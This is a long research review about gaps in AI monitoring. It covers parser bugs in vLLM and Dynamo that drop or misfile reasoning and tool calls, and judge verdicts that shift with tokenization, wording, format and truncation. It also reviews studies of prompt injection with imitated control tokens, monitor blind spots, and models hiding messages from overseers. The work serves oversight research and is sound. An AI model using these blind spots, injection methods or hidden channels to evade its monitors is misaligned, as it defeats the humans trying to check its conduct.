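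In May 2026 several developers traced lost text to streamed pieces that spanned the boundary between reasoning and a tool call. As ashwing (2026) explains in *Preserve reasoning in streaming deltas spanning phase boundary*, one parser extracted the reasoning and stored it in a variable, then the tool-call parser processed the same piece and overwrote that variable with its own result. The end of the reasoning never reached the client, and no error appeared.

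ashwing reproduced the fault by feeding the parser sample output in pieces of three, four, five and six tokens. Without the repair, the test failed at sizes four and five, but ashwing lists no failure at three or six. Whether the words survived therefore seems to have depended on where the pieces happened to be cut. This is strong evidence of accidental loss, because the software dropped harmless test text from the same position.

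*Preserve reasoning, content, and role fields on streaming boundary delta transitions* (Alex-ai-future, 2026) calls pieces that span the boundary "extremely common" under speculative decoding. *Fix streaming boundary delta losing content and role fields in DelegatingParser* (QingZhou-YangHY, 2026) reports that the overwriting could also remove the first characters after the reasoning and the speaker label.

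Each loss was only a few tokens, and a judge could usually have followed the rest. But the lost tokens came just before a tool call, where a model often announces the call or gives the reason for it, so losing them could make monitoring harder.

In December 2025, mondaylord (2025) proposed a fix for an earlier bug at the same boundary, which could lose the first token of a tool call. The code handled either reasoning or tool calls at each step, so when reasoning ended partway through a step, the code didn't process tool calls in the rest of that step. Three months later, another developer found the same structure in a different part of vLLM.

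### Tool calls dropped

That developer was voipmonitor (2026), whose pull request 35936 mainly concerned a setting that requires a model to call a tool. With this setting on, vLLM bypassed the parser that the operator had chosen for the model and accepted only JSON, but Qwen3 can write its calls in XML. At first the mismatch caused a visible error. Then someone else's fix for a crash suppressed the error, and according to voipmonitor, vLLM began to drop these calls silently.

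voipmonitor's own patch nearly added another loss. Fragments of tool calls were leaking into the answer field, so one version deleted any answer text after tool parsing. voipmonitor reversed this because a model sometimes ignores the requirement and answers in words, and the client would then have received an empty response.

A second fault made vLLM miss tool calls. *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think* (ZenoAFfectionate, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 can write a tool call before it has closed its reasoning. vLLM separated the reasoning first and searched only the remaining text for calls, so the response had a full reasoning field and an empty list of tool calls.

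Users of several other Qwen models reported similar problems. One tried the patch on a Qwen3.6 server, and the share of clean results rose from about 20% to about 40% in 20 runs. The test was small, but it suggests that this was one of several faults. The patch could also have caused answers to be lost, because it placed the recovered tool call ahead of the answer and the next parser discarded any text that followed a call.

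These faults harm reliability more than monitoring. If the tool executor takes its calls from the same parsed response as the log, a dropped call never runs, and the agent stalls or tries again. The faults endanger oversight when the executor and the monitor use different parsers. Dropped calls also matter to an investigator who wants to know what a model attempted, such as deleting a database, even if a parsing bug stopped it.

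### Output cut off early

When a reply hits its token limit, the stop reason normally shows that it was truncated. *Detect MTP truncation at reasoning-to-tool-call boundary* (ToastyTheBot, 2026) describes a case in vLLM where the stop reason was wrong. Speculative decoding sometimes produced an end-of-output token just as the model was moving from reasoning to a tool call. vLLM stopped there and discarded the remaining tokens in the batch. The client received reasoning with no answer or tool call, and the stop reason indicated a normal end.

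ToastyTheBot measured this in about 0.25% of requests on a busy server running Qwen3.6, and never with speculative decoding off. That is rare for a single request but not for a long agent session. If every step carried the same independent risk, a session of 400 steps would have about a 63% chance of at least one such break:

1 − 0.9975^400 ≈ 0.63

The figure comes from a setup that one company had already patched in several other ways, so it may not hold elsewhere. The proposed fix detects responses that contain reasoning but no answer or tool call, even though tools were available and generation stopped normally. It reports an error so that the client can retry, but it does not recover the missing text.

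Programs also handle incomplete tool calls differently. In vLLM's current code, newer parsers deliberately drop the incomplete markup, while older ones return it as ordinary text. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026) recovers truncated calls at the end of a reply, though an experimental Dynamo parser for some models drops any parameter value that was cut off. If an operator served a model with Dynamo but rebuilt the monitor's transcript with one of vLLM's newer parsers, a truncated call could reach the tool but be missing from the transcript, even though both programs worked as intended.

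### Which repairs reached the released code

| Fault | Proposed repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 reasoning recorded as empty | None in the forum thread | vLLM now ships a dedicated GLM-4.7 parser |
| End of reasoning overwritten | 42691, with rivals 43055, 43201 and 43649 | vLLM merged 42691 on May 23, 2026; the rivals closed unmerged |
| Calls lost when a tool was required | 35936 | Open in late March 2026; the current code solves part of the problem |
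| Calls left inside the reasoning | 39055 | Open with merge conflicts in late May 2026; the current code takes another route |
| Truncation reported as a normal stop | 41467 | A draft in May 2026 |

The overwriting fault has the clearest resolution. Alex-ai-future objected that 42691 restored only the reasoning and could still lose the text after it. vLLM's current code restores the saved reasoning and passes the text after the marker to the tool-call parser, which seems to address the objection.

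vLLM's current Qwen3 parser also treats the start of a tool call as the end of the reasoning, whether or not the model has written the closing marker. This addresses the fault in 39055 without that patch. It also changes what a monitor receives, because text that one version filed as a thought now counts as an action.

The fault in 35936 is only partly fixed. Some parsers now fall back to the model's own format when a tool call is required. For the others, if the output is not valid JSON, the code still suppresses the error, returns no tool calls and empties the answer field. Whatever the model wrote after its reasoning then appears in neither the tool calls nor the answer field, and a reader could easily conclude that the model had stopped without doing anything.

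NVIDIA says Dynamo 1.3.0, released in July 2026, closes every known tool-calling defect for the models it already supported. This does not rule out undiscovered defects. The same release added a one-time warning for a combination of settings that silently strips the markers a parser needs, leaving raw markup in the answer.

### Telling a model fault from a parser fault

NVIDIA's remark about "subtle behavioral differences" between serving programs implies that changing the program can change the transcript. The company's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* says that model failures and parser failures are "indistinguishable" from the response alone. If a call is missing, the model may not have written one, may have written a malformed one, or may have written a valid one that the parser lost.

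To separate these cases, NVIDIA asks users to repeat the request with token probabilities switched on. The response then includes the exact bytes of each token, which engineers can use to rebuild the output as it was before parsing. For models that write in several channels, such as gpt-oss and Kimi K2, this recovers only the answer channel, so it would not help explain missing reasoning.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2, shows how large the effect of such faults can be. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, publishes a test of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, 1,286 replies ended in a tool call and all the calls were valid. The engineer's first run on vLLM produced 248 such replies, of which 218 were valid.

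The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM failed to pass a setting to the chat template, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passed only settings that the template code declared explicitly, and it discarded this one without an error.
- vLLM converted empty messages in the history into a list. The template expected plain text and printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
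- The model sometimes gave a call an identifier in a slightly different format, often copied from the conversation history. vLLM's parser failed on the identifier and discarded an otherwise valid call.

Only the third cause involved lost output. The first, which accounted for most of the failures, changed what the model wrote, so 218 out of 1,286 is not the share of calls that a parser lost. The prompt faults still matter when judging the model's conduct, because a transcript of the messages would look normal even though the model had received something else.

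After the repairs, the model attempted 1,325 calls and 1,007 were valid, or 76%. (The account's text gives 971, but Moonshot's results also list 1,007.) Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request had not offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the chat. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate. The same model therefore appears more reliable on Moonshot's service than on one without this restriction, and a log from Moonshot's service would not show the model's tendency to make such calls.

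The differences extend beyond vLLM. *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives Moonshot AI's results from November 2025 for one version of Kimi K2 on 16 services and serving programs. The share of valid tool calls ranged from 72% to 100%, and one host recorded about half as many attempted calls as Moonshot did. Gaps this large among hosts of the same model are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not separate parser faults from other causes. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the service used as the standard.

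Moonshot's later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes many early complaints to users choosing the wrong sampling settings. But it also calls differences between outside services and Moonshot's own "widespread". It warns that users may be unable to tell a defect in the model from one in the engineering, which is also a problem for an auditor comparing two transcripts.

### How far the reports can be generalised

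A bug report exists only if somebody noticed a fault, suspected the software and wrote it up. A crash is easier to notice than a missing clause at the end of some reasoning, so bug trackers probably under-represent the failures that matter most for monitoring.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five open-source serving programs. More than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, including wrong output and features that failed while the program kept running. The researchers counted only resolved reports, and they excluded closed-source programs because they could not see those programs' bug reports.

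*Ekka* (2026) focuses on silent errors, where a program gives bad results without reporting a problem. The researchers collected 90 from vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, and built a tool to diagnose such errors. Although both programs are heavily used and have public bug trackers, the tool also found four new silent errors, which the developers confirmed.

Silent errors are no easier to notice in the agent software that runs on top of serving software. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) concludes that the final response is often not enough to reveal them. The evidence may be in the tool log, in changes to the user's files or in a long series of steps. In one case from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticing the failure meant comparing the steps the agent described with the tool calls it had actually made.

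These reports don't establish how often deployed systems lose or misfile output. Only ToastyTheBot's gives failures as a share of requests, and it covers a single server. Large laboratories may use private serving software built around their own models, and this software could well have fewer mismatches. Moonshot's perfect score on its own service is some evidence for this, although the company designed the test. But fewer outside users can inspect private software's code and report faults.

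The reports also don't show that any model intended to hide something. The people who wrote them found ordinary programming errors, such as an overwritten variable or a suppressed exception, that would affect harmless text just as readily. They were trying to make tools work and had no reason to test whether malformed output became more common when a model had something to conceal.

### What 98% coverage is worth

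Suppose software records 98% of a model's messages whole, and a monitor catches 90% of the violations in complete messages. Assume that it catches none in incomplete ones. If the losses are random with respect to violations, the overall detection rate is

0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882

or 88.2%. Losing 2% of the messages has cost less than two percentage points of detection, which most operators would probably accept.

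The result depends heavily on the word "random". Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 contain violations and 200 are incomplete. The average coverage is 98% in every row of this table:

| Which messages are incomplete | Violations recorded whole | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| A random 200 | 98 | 88.2 |
| 200 of the 2,000 messages with tool calls, which include all the violations | 90 | 81 |
| All 100 violations and 100 others | 0 | 0 |

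The middle row can occur without the model trying to evade the monitor. Several of the vLLM faults occurred at the switch from reasoning to a tool call, and an agent's most harmful conduct usually involves tools. If faults concentrate there, coverage of the risky messages is worse than the average. In the last row, 98% average coverage doesn't guarantee that the monitor sees any violation whole, because there are more incomplete messages than violations. Average coverage guarantees a useful minimum only when violations outnumber incomplete messages. With 1,000 violations, at least 800 would survive whole and the monitor would catch about 720.

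An incomplete message is often still useful. A judge could still catch a plan to steal data if only the last four words of the reasoning were missing. Losing a whole tool call is more serious, so an operator would need to know what was lost as well as how often.

Monitoring can miss one group of users in a private system, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company found its biological-weapons classifier had not covered these conversations. The cause was a missing check rather than a parser fault, and the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had a model reread the human turns, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found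 no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. The classifier would not have checked that person's conversations.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends that companies report two figures. The first is the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which would at least reveal any type with poor coverage. The second is the fraction of artificial attack transcripts that reach a human reviewer. GovAI notes that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters.

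The second figure comes closer to measuring detection, provided the test starts before the parsing step. If staff insert a finished transcript after that step, the test will miss every fault in the vLLM reports. To include those faults, they would have to send raw model output through the same serving software that handles real sessions, with the same speculative decoding and a similar load.

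## Experiments on how control tokens, format and partial text affect the reader

Even when a monitor receives every character an agent wrote, its verdict can depend on how the text was converted into tokens, how the monitor's instructions were worded, and how much of the output had arrived when it judged. Researchers measured these effects in 2026. In nearly all the experiments, no model was trying to evade a monitor, so the results mostly concern how easily a reader's behaviour changes.

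### Identical text, different token ids

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result. The attack works better if the text imitates the model's chat template markers, so that the hidden instructions look like a new turn. The serving software may convert an imitated marker into a real control token or into several ordinary tokens, and a text log looks the same either way.

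*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this difference matters. It uses InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a simulated tool result that contains a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next turn calls the attacker's tool. For each model, the researchers sampled 400 cases in which the tool would do direct harm and 400 in which it would steal data. They kept the text of each case fixed and varied only the token ids.

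Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and this could affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore built a comparison prompt that kept the control tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, until both prompts had the same number of tokens. They call the remaining difference in attack success the identity gap:

identity gap = success with control tokens − success with ordinary tokens

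| Model | Attack | Control tokens | Ordinary tokens | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 points |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 points |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 points |
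| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 points |

In three of the four model families, ordinary encoding lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. Adding the extra tokens to a prompt that kept its control tokens changed success by at most 1.7 points. The researchers ran every comparison at least three times and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant every time. Only the difference for the data-stealing attack on Qwen3-8B did not meet this standard.

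Qwen3-8B seems to use its reasoning to recognise an imitated turn from its wording. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning, the identity gap for direct harm widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points, mostly because the version with ordinary tokens became much less effective. With control tokens, the model apparently didn't need to work out from the text that a new turn had begun.

This may explain why an earlier study of Qwen3-8B by Deng and colleagues found no effect. When they split the markers, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change on their own data, but the probability had started above 99% in every case, so it could hardly show whether the attack had weakened. The same probability fell by 40 points on Llama-3.1.

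A model reads each token as a learned list of numbers, called a vector. On Llama-3.1, Zhan and colleagues kept the prompt the same but replaced each control token's vector with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it out. Attack success fell from 98.2% to 58.4%. In the three pairs of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version also favoured real control tokens more than its base model did. They suggest that models learn this preference during post-training, when control tokens appear only at genuine turn boundaries.

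The effect was smaller in complete tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs an agent's tools and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

### A safeguard that misses tool markers

Developers can tell Hugging Face's tokenizer software to encode control tokens as ordinary text, but the option works only for tokens that the model's configuration labels "special". Many configurations don't label their tool-protocol tokens this way, although these tokens mark where a tool call or result begins and ends. With the option on, the software still encodes them as control tokens and reports no error.

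Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The option left tool-protocol tokens uncovered in 33 of those configurations, which are used by 255 of the models (64%). An attack that imitated only tool-protocol markers still produced identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on every tested model that had such tokens. The census doesn't show how many deployments rely on the option, and some developers may filter tool results in other ways.

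Even encoding every control token as ordinary text would not stop a determined attacker. The researchers applied this defence and then searched for alternative spellings of the tokens. The best alternative for each model came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the attack success rate without any defence. The encoding therefore seems worth having against standard attacks, but it does not make untrusted text safe to read.

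These experiments tested untrusted text that enters an agent, using open-weight models whose operators control the tokenizer. They did not test a monitor, but they are relevant because the agent transcript that a language-model judge reads is also untrusted text. If the software that builds the judge's prompt turns characters in the transcript into the judge's own control tokens, the judge may treat part of the transcript as a new turn. A direct test would hold a transcript fixed, vary its encoding and count how often the judge's verdict changed. The effect on verdicts could be quite different in size from the effect in these experiments, because choosing a verdict is a different task from choosing a tool.

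### Changing the judge's instructions

A judge's verdict can also change when its operator rewords the instructions, even if the agent's output stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall assessment. Half of the 12 versions also gave the judge an expert persona. The judge assessed six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for a total of about 28,800 judgments.

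For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this 24.2-point range came from surface wording, since the rate still varied by up to 20.1 points among three versions with the same structure and the same use of a persona. The rate varied less for other models, and by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1.

The judge's rate changed by 39.6 points on copyright, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase does harm, but by at most 5.4 points in any other category, and by 3.5 points on cybercrime. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about ten points. The headline figure of 24.2 probably overstates how much wording would matter to a monitor that looks for cyberattacks or weapons.

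Zhang had no human labels to show which version of the instructions was most accurate. Zhang also didn't measure how often the judge's answer would change when given the same prompt again, so some of the differences between versions could be noise.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges that read transcripts of agents. The researchers kept each transcript fixed and rewrote the safety policy that the judge had to apply. They counted a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators all agreed that it preserved the meaning. To control for verdicts that change without any rewrite, they also repeated the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical prompts.

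They tested four small, cheap judges on 200 to 500 transcripts each. Equivalent rewrites changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the noise, though the lowest figure was not statistically significant. The most disruptive rewrite, which moved a policy's exceptions from the individual rules into a section at the start, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the noise. In one example, a judge repeatedly called a transcript unsafe although the agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but called it safe once the exceptions came first, even though none of them applied.

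The researchers also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The switch changed 32% to 71% of them, nearly all from unsafe to safe. This was several times the effect of any rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, which seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. But the equivalent rewrites still changed a few percent of verdicts, which is a lot for a monitor that reads millions of messages.

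A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after equivalent rewrites than after simple repetition. The researchers still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases. Those changes could be ordinary noise if the rewrites caused no extra ones. One judge is not enough to show that more capable judges avoid the problem. Operators also often choose small judges because the judge has to check everything an agent does.

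In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested more judges, but not on safety. They gave 25 judges 880 items, using two wordings of the same question, and also repeated each wording unchanged. The tasks were to check a statement's accuracy, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, and choose the better of two responses.

Beyond the effect of repetition, rewording reduced a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing a response and 3.4 for relevance. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after the researchers adjusted for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded their 2-point threshold. A monitor that scores suspicion from 1 to 5 may therefore be less consistent than one that answers yes or no, although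 coherence is vaguer than most safety rules.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that one judge looked less sensitive to wording when it ran inside agent software than when they called it directly. Inside the agent software, the judge was less consistent even on identical prompts, so rewording had less agreement left to reduce. An operator who measured only how much rewording reduced agreement would have mistaken an unreliable judge for a stable one.

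### Changing the answer format

The required answer format can also affect a model's judgement. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't flatly contradict each other, since 3 is a middling score, but a rule that counted scores of 3 or more as similar would give the opposite result from the yes-or-no question.

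The researchers looked for the cause inside five open-weight models on five judging tasks, none of them specifically about agent safety. They compared each model's activity on pairs of inputs that deserved different ratings, then restored selected connections to see which ones recovered the difference. Restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Rating and classification shared many components in the middle and later layers, while separate components near the output converted the judgment into the requested form.

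Feldhus and colleagues infer that much of the inconsistency comes from this last conversion and that the underlying judgment is steadier. If so, a developer could avoid the conversion by reading the judgment from the network. The separation was less clean in Gemma-3-12B, where disabling the shared components also damaged factual knowledge more than disabling a random set of the same size. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

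A judge's answer can also be unreadable. Weng and colleagues asked for verdicts in JSON, but Gemini-3-Flash returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons after the policy was rewritten. They excluded these cases when calculating this judge's 7.6% rate of changed verdicts. Counting them all as changed would raise the rate to 26.6%. When a live monitor returns an unreadable verdict, its operator still has to decide whether the agent may continue.

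Truncation can also affect the judge's answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judge 1,024 tokens because some write an introduction before their verdict. A tighter limit can cut a judge off partway through, and software may then store the fragment as its answer.

### Changing the text the judge reads

All the judges in those experiments read the same material before and after the change. Changing that material is a more important test for evasion, because a model controls its own output but usually not the judge's instructions. Zhang cites an experiment by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes to the style of a model's output raised a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful outputs that it passes, by up to 24 points. Zhang also cites Schwinn and colleagues, who found that judges did little better than chance on some material produced by attacks. Both results suggest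 that a judge validated on ordinary outputs could fail on unusual ones.

Leaving text out can mislead judges as well. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) tested a method that shortens a model's answers by withholding sentences that seem to repeat earlier ones. The first version got better automatic scores than simple truncation on hundreds of prompts. But when the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that most of the omissions had made the answers less useful, which two automatic judges of different kinds had missed. The damage was not to safety, and the finding depends on the researchers' own reading. Still, a judge that cannot tell when necessary content is absent may also miss a gap in a transcript.

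*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives a small example from an AI dental hygiene coach, in which judges scored 35 truncated replies and 365 complete ones. Qwen3.8-27B gave the truncated replies a much lower average score for relevance, 0.607 against 0.990. Granite-4.2-30B's scores for correctness hardly differed, at 0.936 and 0.935. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated replies slightly higher for completeness, 0.807 against 0.781, when they should have scored lower. The two groups contained different replies, so differences other than truncation could account for some of the results.

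Researchers sometimes shorten the judge's input deliberately. In *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a cheaper way to run certain models, one safety classifier received the first 1,024 tokens of each answer and another the first 512, so neither could detect harm that began after its limit. For gpt-oss, the classifiers received only the text after the final-answer marker, or the whole output if the marker was missing. An error in that marker would change how much of the model's reasoning they received. These choices may have been harmless for short answers, but a monitor built the same way would have a predictable blind spot.

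### Deciding before the output is complete

Online monitors read output as the model produces it, so they can stop harmful text or actions early. They also have to decide with less evidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe their performance with three measures:

- The false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any point.
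- Power is the share of unsafe outputs that trigger one.
- Detection delay is the average fraction of an unsafe output that the model has produced when the alarm comes.

The words "at any point" matter. Suppose a monitor checks an output 50 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each check. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

so 39% of safe outputs would trigger one. A threshold that works well for a single check can be far too sensitive for a long session.

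Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by choosing the threshold from complete outputs. An external model scores the safety of the text so far at every step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score first falls below the threshold. The researchers take a set of n safe outputs and measure R, the fraction that would trigger an alarm. They then use the highest threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen false alarm limit

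With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, at most four of the 99 may trigger an alarm. This keeps the expected false alarm rate within the limit, provided that later outputs resemble those in the sample. That condition would fail if the model wrote differently once it was being monitored.

The researchers compared this single threshold with sequential tests, which combine evidence from several steps. On mathematical problems, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. The sequential tests often caught more of them, but much later. On harmful outputs, the single threshold was again faster, but which method caught the most depended on the dataset.

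The score mattered more than the rule for turning it into alarms. The monitor caught nearly every unsafe reply in FineHarm, a dataset of harmful replies, when it used a small classifier trained on that dataset to judge individual tokens. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, its power was below 80% when it used scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The datasets differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the classifiers. In a more controlled test on mathematics, replacing a specialised checking model with the writing model's own confidence in its words reduced power from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm rate of about 30%.

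*From Judgment to Interference* (2025), which introduced FineHarm, found that its monitor achieved at least 95% of the performance of full-text classifiers after reading an average of 18% of the tokens. Deciding this early works only if the part already read contains signs of the harm to come.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called StreamGuard, which is trained to forecast how harmful a reply will become. For each unfinished reply in the training data, four models wrote several continuations, and a safety classifier scored how harmful each one was. StreamGuard learned to predict the average of these scores. A reply that has begun to introduce bomb-making instructions can therefore get a high score before it gives any of them.

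The researchers also tried training on the highest or lowest score in place of the average, which shows the trade between early alarms and errors quite directly:

| Training score | Caught on time | Caught late | Missed | False alarms on safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The first three columns of results come from 813 unsafe replies. The false alarm rate comes from a separate set of harmless replies that resemble answers to dangerous requests, so it could be lower on everyday conversation. Using the highest score caught more unsafe replies on time but also raised more false alarms.

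A detection counted as "on time" if it came by the end of the first sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, so a user could already have read most of that sentence. In 91% of the replies, that sentence was the first one in the reply. The test therefore provides little evidence about long outputs that begin innocently and turn harmful near the end. A model would probably produce such outputs if it had learned that a monitor focused mostly on the beginning.

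Reading the whole reply still gave a modest advantage. On six standard tests, a classifier that read complete replies had an average F1 score of 83.6, compared with 80.4 for its counterpart for unfinished replies and 81.9 for StreamGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful replies caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

### Early alarms in agent sessions

Agents are harder to judge early, because a run can take many steps and each may look reasonable by itself. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of agents' actions and their results, and on whether each run succeeded. They set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly flag about 10% of successful runs. On four benchmarks, it flagged 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs before they ended.

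Huang and colleagues could train PrefixGuard to predict failure within a few steps or at any later time. Longer horizons gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures, because the training labels marked many steps as risky long before anything had gone wrong. They also had a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score a sample of unfinished runs. Without special training, the judge ranked the runs far less accurately than PrefixGuard.

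PrefixGuard predicts whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether it will do something forbidden. Huang and colleagues found that agents broke tool-use rules in 21 of 265 successful customer-service runs. Training a monitor only on success and failure would not teach it to flag these violations.

Results were weaker for web agents. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) used 1,576 runs from two benchmarks to test monitors that could stop a run early. The best monitor caught only about 44% of failures, even when the researchers allowed it to stop up to 20% of the runs that would have succeeded.

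More context does not always help a judge. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared ways of predicting when an agent would violate a safety rule. A judge that read one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. With three steps of context, it caught 57.9% but raised false alarms on 47.1%. A simple statistical model of how risk builds up over a session caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. These percentages fit a test with only 38 violating and 34 safe runs. If so, the extra context added two detections and three false alarms, and those numbers are too small to support a general conclusion about context.

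False alarms also limit how early an operator can reasonably act. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that someone has to investigate every alarm before dismissing it, and that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to later ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of them and flags 5% of the harmless ones will produce about 509 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real.

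Average accuracy can be misleading. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that a monitor may be good at ranking risky sessions above safe ones but still not give usable first alerts at a low false alarm rate. An operator with few reviewers has to set a stricter threshold, so alarms come later and the monitor misses more violations.

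## Experiments on whether models can hide messages in ordinary text

A monitor can receive every word a model wrote and still miss a message hidden in the wording. Cachin's bound limits what a warden can detect from text alone, but it doesn't show whether language models can write text that hides messages from a warden. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking models to hide messages.

### The usual experiment

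One model, the encoder, gets an everyday request, a short private message and a rule for hiding the message. It has to write an answer that looks normal. A second model, the decoder, gets the request, the answer and the rule, and tries to recover the message. Some experiments add a monitor, which sees the request and the answer but not the rule, and rates how suspicious the answer looks. The main measure is end-to-end recovery, the share of messages that the decoder gets right.

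In an early study, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and found modest abilities. Pairs of GPT-4 models got a message past an overseer about 26% of the time. Without discussing it, two copies of GPT-4 agreed on a simple hiding scheme in about 56% of attempts and on a complex one in only about 16%. The researchers concluded that models of that time could not use advanced techniques and that monitoring, combined with standard security, would probably contain the risk. They also warned that GPT-4 was a large improvement on earlier models.

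Later work by Mathew and colleagues showed that hidden communication could develop when models were rewarded for results under an overseer, and that oversight and paraphrasing did not reliably stop it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models could pass hidden messages when prompted. Both later projects relied heavily on end-to-end recovery.

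### What recovery can establish

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined that measure in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They collected 400 replies from each of three models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) under each of six rules, or 7,200 in all. The private messages were phrases of up to four words, and another run of the same model tried to decode them.

The researchers also wrote a verifier, a program that knows the private message and checks whether a fixed set of procedures can reconstruct it from the reply. A separate check looked for replies that simply stated the message. Comparing these checks with the decoder's answers gives the following breakdown:

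| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Decoder recovered the message, and the verifier found it hidden in the reply | 3,861 |
| Decoder recovered the message, which the reply stated openly | 14 |
| Decoder recovered the message, but neither check found it | 946 |
| Decoder failed, but the verifier found the message | 168 |
| Decoder failed and the verifier found nothing, or the decoder's result was missing | 2,211 |

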